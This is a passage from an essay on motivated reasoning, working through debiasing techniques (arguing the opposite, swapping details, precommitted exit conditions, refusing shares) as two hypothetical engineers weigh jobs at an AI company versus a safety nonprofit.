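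The biased judge's "refuse" is much stronger evidence. The judge says it 5% of the time when joining is right and 20% of the time when joining is wrong, so it lowers the chance that joining is right to 20%, just as a "refuse" from the fair judge would. If Hanna ever concludes that she should turn the job down, she should take that seriously. Milan should take it just as seriously if he concludes that he should have accepted his.

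These percentages are invented, and Hanna doesn't know her own. But they show that a useful test has to lower her chance of saying "join" when joining is wrong, without lowering it equally when joining is right. She can't solve the problem by always refusing whatever she wants, because her answer would then be the same whether joining was right or wrong.

### Why knowing about the bias isn't enough

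Hanna has read a good deal about motivated reasoning, but that may not protect her from it. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described the bias blind spot, people's tendency to notice biases in others more than in themselves. In one of their experiments, people compared themselves with their peers and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Most of those who had rated themselves above average still said their ratings were accurate or even too modest.

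This seems to happen partly because people judge others by what they do but look for their own biases by examining their thoughts. Hanna could search her thoughts for greed and honestly find none. Being clever wouldn't help much either. In 2012 Richard West and colleagues found that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's.

Training people to avoid cognitive biases helps a little. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Pooling results from 41 of the studies, the researchers estimated that training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a typical trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. But every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws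 in its methods, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the students went on to make better decisions in their own lives.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training works when nobody reminds people to use it. Business students in Paris spent about an hour and a half playing a detective video game that gave them feedback on their mistakes. Some played before an unannounced exercise in one of their ordinary courses, and others played after it. In the exercise, they had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The engine was almost certain to fail, but students could see this only by comparing two separate graphs.

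Of the 290 students in the analysis, 72.2% of those who hadn't yet played the game made the wrong choice, which was to race. A smaller majority, 58.8%, of those who had played it did the same. That is a fall of about 19%, although the paper's abstract gives 29%. The students had picked their own training dates, so the two groups might have differed anyway. But the gap was larger among students who trained within three days before or after the exercise, who were probably more alike. The training also shrank the students' bias blind spot by half a standard deviation.

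The training would take Hanna only an evening, and it might make her less biased and less confident, as it did the students. But if she then thought of herself as a trained reasoner, she might check her work less.

### Judging the company before seeing the offer

Hanna would probably do better to control what she knows when she makes a judgement. The advisers in *Bribing the Self* gave less self-serving advice when they evaluated the investments before learning about their commission. Similarly, an engineer who hasn't had an offer yet can write down what she thinks of the company and the job, and send this to a friend, before she lets the recruiter tell her what it pays.

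Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, studied whether people would choose this protection for themselves. Each adviser recommended one of two gambles to a client and earned a 15-cent commission if they recommended a particular one. The adviser also saw a clue about which gamble was better. When the clue favored the other gamble, 79% of advisers who had learned about the commission first recommended the one that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the clue first. Showing both at once was no better than showing the commission first.

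When the clue agreed with the commission, the figures were 89% and 86%. By Bayes' rule, these numbers imply that the advice was weak evidence in either order. Suppose a client starts at even odds and hears an adviser recommend the gamble that pays the adviser. The chance that the clue favoured that gamble rises to 53% if the adviser saw the commission first, and to 58% if the adviser saw the clue first.

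Many people chose the worse order, which was to see the commission before the clue. When the choice was free, 55% of a general online sample wanted to see the commission first, as did 45% of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. When seeing the commission first cost a third of the commission, 41% still paid. When seeing the clue first cost the same amount, 30% paid.

The experimenters sometimes overruled these choices at random to check whether wanting to be fair was enough, and found that it wasn't. Among advisers who wanted to see the clue first, those who did were 9 percentage points less likely to make the self-serving recommendation than those who didn't. Advisers who didn't get the order they wanted behaved much the same whichever order they had wanted. Multiplying the stakes by 10 or 100 made no clear difference to the effect of the order, though only 110 people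 took part at the highest stakes, where the commission was still only $15.

It is too late for Hanna to do this with her own offer, but she can still do it with things she hasn't found out yet. For example, before she asks the hiring manager how many people move from the training team to safety, she can write down what answer would be good enough. If she waits until she has heard the number, she will probably decide it is good enough, whatever it is.

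An engineer who tries to judge a job without knowing its pay can still cheat without meaning to, because everyone knows these jobs pay well. She could also write an assessment so vague that it would fit any offer, or quietly revise it later, so a friend should keep the original.

### Arguing the opposite case

Hanna could also make the best case she can against the job. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared this approach with trying to be fair. In one of their experiments, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The experimenters asked some of them to be as objective as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more, perhaps because people who only try to be fair don't know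 what to do differently.

Similar exercises have helped in other settings. In a survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in Britain, a brief exercise reduced the influence of an irrelevant number on people's judgements, though its effect seemed to depend on the context. The MBA students who had to list the weaknesses in their own side of the lawsuit settled far more often than those who did not.

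Hanna should write a case against taking the job that Milan, who refuses such jobs, would endorse, and then show it to him. If he says she has left out his main reason, she should revise it. They could also argue each other's side for an evening. In an online discussion of motivated reasoning, one person described doing this for a week with a religious opponent after months of argument. Two weeks later, the opponent said he had become an agnostic atheist. This is only one anecdote, told by the person who didn't change his mind.

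The easiest way to cheat is to write a weak case and then refute it. Hanna might reasonably object that she has heard all these arguments before. If she has examined a hundred arguments against a view and found them all weak, she has some reason to expect the next one to be weak too. But she should then be able to state the best of them in a way its supporters would accept.

### Swapping the company, the pay or the starting point

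Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) recommends several thought experiments that change one detail of a situation. Would this evidence seem as convincing if it supported the other side? Would you judge this behaviour the same way if another group did it? Would you still hold this view if the people around you dropped it? What would you advise someone else with this problem?

Galef illustrates the last question with Intel, which was losing money on memory chips in 1985. Andy Grove, its president, asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board replaced them both. Moore said a new boss would get out of memory chips, so they decided to do that themselves.

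Hanna can apply the same idea to the company by reading its safety promises as if a rival had made them. She can also imagine that the nonprofit pays $600,000 a year and the company pays $200,000, and see whether her view of either organisation changes.

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to check whether someone simply prefers things as they are. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something should also consider whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. There may be a good explanation, such as the disruption any change would cause.

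Hanna can also imagine that she already works on the training team and the nonprofit offers her a job at a third of the pay. If she would stay on the training team, but would also stay at the nonprofit if she had started there, her preference depends more on where she starts than on the jobs. This test will be more useful in three years, when the training team really will be her starting point.

These swaps have less evidence behind them than arguing the opposite case does. The main exception is Galef's question about evidence for the other side, which is almost the same as what Lord and colleagues asked people to consider. Nobody seems to have shown that the other swaps improve people's decisions. Hanna could easily imagine herself giving the answers she would like to give, so she should use real documents where she can. For example, a friend could switch the names in two companies' safety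 policies and ask her to grade them.

If Hanna's answer changes when she swaps one company for another, that doesn't prove she is biased. One company may deserve more trust because it has kept more of its promises. But she should be able to say which fact justifies the difference, and check that she knew it before the swap.

### Asking someone with nothing at stake

Other people may judge Hanna's situation better than she can. In 2014 the psychologists Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross reported that people reasoned more wisely when they thought about a friend's partner being unfaithful than when they thought about their own partner being unfaithful. For example, they were more willing to recognise the limits of their knowledge. People also predict others' behaviour better than their own, as in the study of the daffodil sale.

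Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested a more limited way for outsiders to help, letting other participants choose the order in which advisers saw the information. These participants were more likely to show advisers the clue first when their own pay depended on the client getting good advice. So Hanna could let a friend with no stake in the result decide what she reads and when.

Well-informed advisers with no stake are hard to find, because most people who know these companies well have shares, grants, friends or a public position to protect. Hanna could ask two people whose stakes would bias them in opposite directions. If a company employee advises her not to join, or a campaigner advises her to accept, that is much more informative than the advice she would expect from them.

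She could also ask people until someone agrees with her. Suppose she consults five independent advisers, each as good as the fair judge, and mentions only one who says "join". If joining is wrong, there is still about a 67% chance that at least one of the five will say "join". The chance that joining is right therefore rises only to about 60%, instead of the 80% she would get from a single adviser chosen in advance. She should decide whom to ask before she asks anyone, and wait until each adviser has answered before telling that adviser what the others said.

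The adviser's advice also depends on what Hanna tells them. If she spends ten minutes on the company and mentions the nonprofit at the end, she will mostly hear her own opinion back. She would do better to send both job descriptions with the names and pay removed.

### Writing down what would change the decision

Hanna can prepare for later mistakes by writing down her cruxes now. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that people making complicated decisions should state their cruxes, the beliefs their decisions depend on. He thinks they should then either admit it when events disprove those beliefs or say publicly that their cruxes have changed. He prefers individuals to do this for themselves, because it is hard to hold anyone to a group's statement.

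Ngo thinks it would have helped if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, because employees and outsiders could then have responded appropriately when the company began advancing the frontier. When Ngo wrote, no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over that change, and he suspected they had gradually got used to it.

Hanna needs to set a date and conditions for leaving, though Ngo doesn't ask people to do either. "I'll leave if I'm not doing any good" would rarely force her out, because she could always hope to do some good next year. She could write, "If no safety team has offered me a job by 1 January 2030, I will give notice that month." Her friend could check this without knowing anything about AI, and could promise to phone her on that date.

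Some evidence supports plans of this kind. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of plans that specify when, where and how someone will act. People who made such plans were more likely to reach their goals, with an average effect of about 0.65 standard deviations. But many of these goals were things like exercising more, which require giving up much less than resigning does. People often fail to object or leave when they said they would, and Hanna's unvested shares will still give her a reason to stay even if she sets a date.

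She could also choose conditions that will never be met, or reinterpret them when they are. Good reasons to change a plan come up, so she should be allowed to change the conditions, but she should have to tell the friend why before the date arrives.

When the date comes, Hanna may be unsure whether to leave. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) tested whether people in this position are too cautious. Levitt invited people who couldn't make a decision to toss a virtual coin on his website. Of the 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 were about quitting a job.

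Many people followed the result of the coin toss. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, those whose toss came up in favor of a change were 11 percentage points more likely to make one. Six months later they were also happier, by roughly a quarter of a point on average. The paper describes the happiness scale as both seven-point and ten-point, but average scores of about seven suggest that it was ten-point.

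If the coin affected people's happiness only by changing what they did, the whole difference must come from the roughly one in nine who made a change because of the coin. Dividing a quarter of a point by 0.11 gives a gain of about 2.2 points for those people, with a standard error of 0.65. There was no clear gain after two months.

The estimated gain from quitting a job was 5.2 points, which is implausibly large. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the coin changed the quitting rate by only 7 percentage points. With a standard error of 2.3, the true gain could easily be less than one point or more than nine. Levitt's volunteers also tended to be young, male, highly educated fans of his work, and many never answered the later survey.

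The results still suggest that people who are torn about leaving tend to wait too long. But Levitt measured people's own happiness, so his results can't show whether Hanna's resignation would make AI safer. They also can't help her choose between her two offers, since she would have to quit the payments firm for either.

His data give another reason to be wary of promises, though. Across all the questions, among people who had said they were certain to make a change but whose coin toss came up against it, fewer than half had made the change two months later.

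### Removing the motive

All these tests are meant to correct Hanna's reasoning without changing her motives for wanting one answer. She could also weaken those motives, for example by keeping her spending low enough to live on the nonprofit's salary and by staying close to friends who don't work in AI.

Turning down shares is harder, because it means giving up real money. Carlsmith's decision to accept shares in Anthropic started a long argument among his readers. One reader thought refusing them was among the most basic precautions for someone in his position, because Carlsmith would be helping to evaluate Claude's character and shouldn't stand to lose a huge sum if he decided it was unsafe to continue.

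An Anthropic employee who held shares disagreed. The employee had argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and couldn't recall thinking about the shares while doing so. Colleagues, status and the fear of hurting people's feelings seemed much stronger influences. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that affects their decisions. The employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably be unconvinced.

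Pronin's work supports that reply, since people can't rule out a bias by looking inside themselves. The employee could still be right that colleagues matter more than shares, because nobody has compared the two. But one reader pointed out that this would be a reason for staff to deal with both, by refusing the shares and having a plan for resisting the opinions of the people around them. The reader also thought that people who are pessimistic about AI need such a plan.

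The readers also disagreed about when owning shares makes someone more believable. People outside the company will probably trust a warning more if it comes from someone without shares, because many suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to promote their products. But colleagues may listen more to someone who would lose money along with them.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He added that shares can do more than bias people, because even an employee who sees that the company should stop might not want to lose the money. But he wasn't willing to turn down so much money lightly. He could give some away, and he wanted security, freedom to choose his next job, and the means to help his family. He admitted that some of these reasons were selfish.

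Carlsmith was also unsure what the general rule on shares should be. If safety staff alone gave up their shares, their jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and fewer good researchers might want them. Companies could avoid this by paying safety staff the same amount in cash, but one employee can't make them do that. He planned to reconsider as he learned more about his role.

The argument for refusing shares seems strongest for leaders and for anyone who helps decide whether a model is safe enough, because their decisions can greatly affect the share price. It is weaker for Hanna, who would rarely make such decisions. But her shares could still affect whether she leaves, which matters a great deal to her plan.

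She could pledge some of her shares to charity instead. The Anthropic employee had made a legally binding pledge to give away half. According to another employee, the company matches early staff's share donations 3 to 1, on up to half of their equity, and later staff's 1 to 1, on up to a quarter. A pledge could do a lot of good, but it doesn't make the donor neutral. With the larger match, each dollar of pledged shares is worth $4 to the charity, so someone who cares a lot about the charity has even more reason to want the share price to rise.

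Refusing the shares would remove that stake and leave Hanna with $320,000 a year, still well above the nonprofit's $200,000. If she would no longer want the job on those terms, that suggests the shares were part of why she wanted it.

### Hanna's results

Suppose Hanna tries all of this over two weeks. Before asking about transfers, she writes down the break-even figure from her calculation: at least 34% of the people who ask to move to safety must succeed. The hiring manager tells her 8 of the last 20 succeeded, or 40%. The manager also says the runner-up is nearly as good and could start the same month, so Hanna lowers the share of harm that depends on her from 0.3 to 0.2. The job has passed the two checks that worried her most.

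Then she writes the case for the nonprofit and shows it to someone who works there. They point out that she assumed she would learn nothing from three years of testing models. She decides that the work would make her 50% more useful, which lowers the later gain from the company job from 20 units to 15.

She imagines the two jobs' salaries swapped and is surprised that she still prefers the company. Then she imagines the work swapped, so that the nonprofit needs someone to run one of the largest computing clusters in the world and the company needs someone to write tests. Now she wants the nonprofit job, and its lack of influence no longer bothers her. She had suspected from the start that the money might be biasing her, but she hadn't considered that how much she would enjoy the work might be biasing her too.

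So refusing the shares wouldn't remove her main motive. Hiding the pay wouldn't have helped much either, since she could tell from the job description what made the role attractive.

Finally, she asks a former colleague who now teaches mathematics and has no connection with AI. For years he has watched her stay late to fix clusters. He thinks that if the move to safety fails, there is a 40% chance she will stay on the training team for another three years, whatever she has promised.

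| Change to the sum | Total |
|---|---|
| Hanna's original guesses | +2.2 |
| Chance of moving to safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Share of harm that depends on her falls from 0.3 to 0.2 | +1.4 |
| Later gain falls from 20 to 15 | 0.0 |
| 40% chance of staying on after a failed move | −1.0 |

Her guesses could easily be wrong by more than 1.0, so a total of −1.0 doesn't prove that the job is bad. But she needed a good reason to make an exception for a job that mainly speeds up AI, and she no longer has one from this sum. She found the problem in two estimates she had hardly questioned: how much she would learn at the nonprofit and whether she would really leave.

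### Milan's results

Milan has turned down a job on a safety team that is still hiring. A friend gives him descriptions of three research projects without naming the organisations. He thinks the most useful is the one that looks for hidden flaws in models before release, and then learns that the team he rejected runs it.

He has been saying that it would be bad for another worried researcher to join that team, so he applies the reversal test and asks whether it would be good if one already there left. He doesn't think it would. He explains that a campaigner who joins makes the company look respectable, and a researcher who leaves quietly doesn't undo that. This answer is coherent, but it is an objection to the publicity, not to the research. He could address much of that objection by saying openly what he thinks of the company when he joins, as Carlsmith did.

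Galef's question about conformity is more uncomfortable. When Milan imagines that his friends would approve, he thinks he would probably take the job. He can't give up his friends as Hanna could give up shares, but he can find out whether he would lose them. He tells two of them that he is thinking of applying again. One is angry for a week, but both still want to see him.

He also writes down the condition he used to mention, that he would change his mind if a company let an outside body stop its training runs. Anthropic has given METR staff access much like an employee's, but not the power to stop training runs, so the condition hasn't been met. He adds a date for checking again.

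What Milan should do now depends on why he refused. If he thought the team's work was useless, that reason is gone, and he should probably apply again. Hanna would then have a weaker case for joining than she started with, and Milan a stronger one, which neither of them wanted. But he may believe that nobody should work for such a company, even to make its models safer, until outsiders can stop it. These tests can't show whether that principle is right. If he keeps to it, he can go on refusing, but he should stop telling people at protests that the safety teams achieve nothing.
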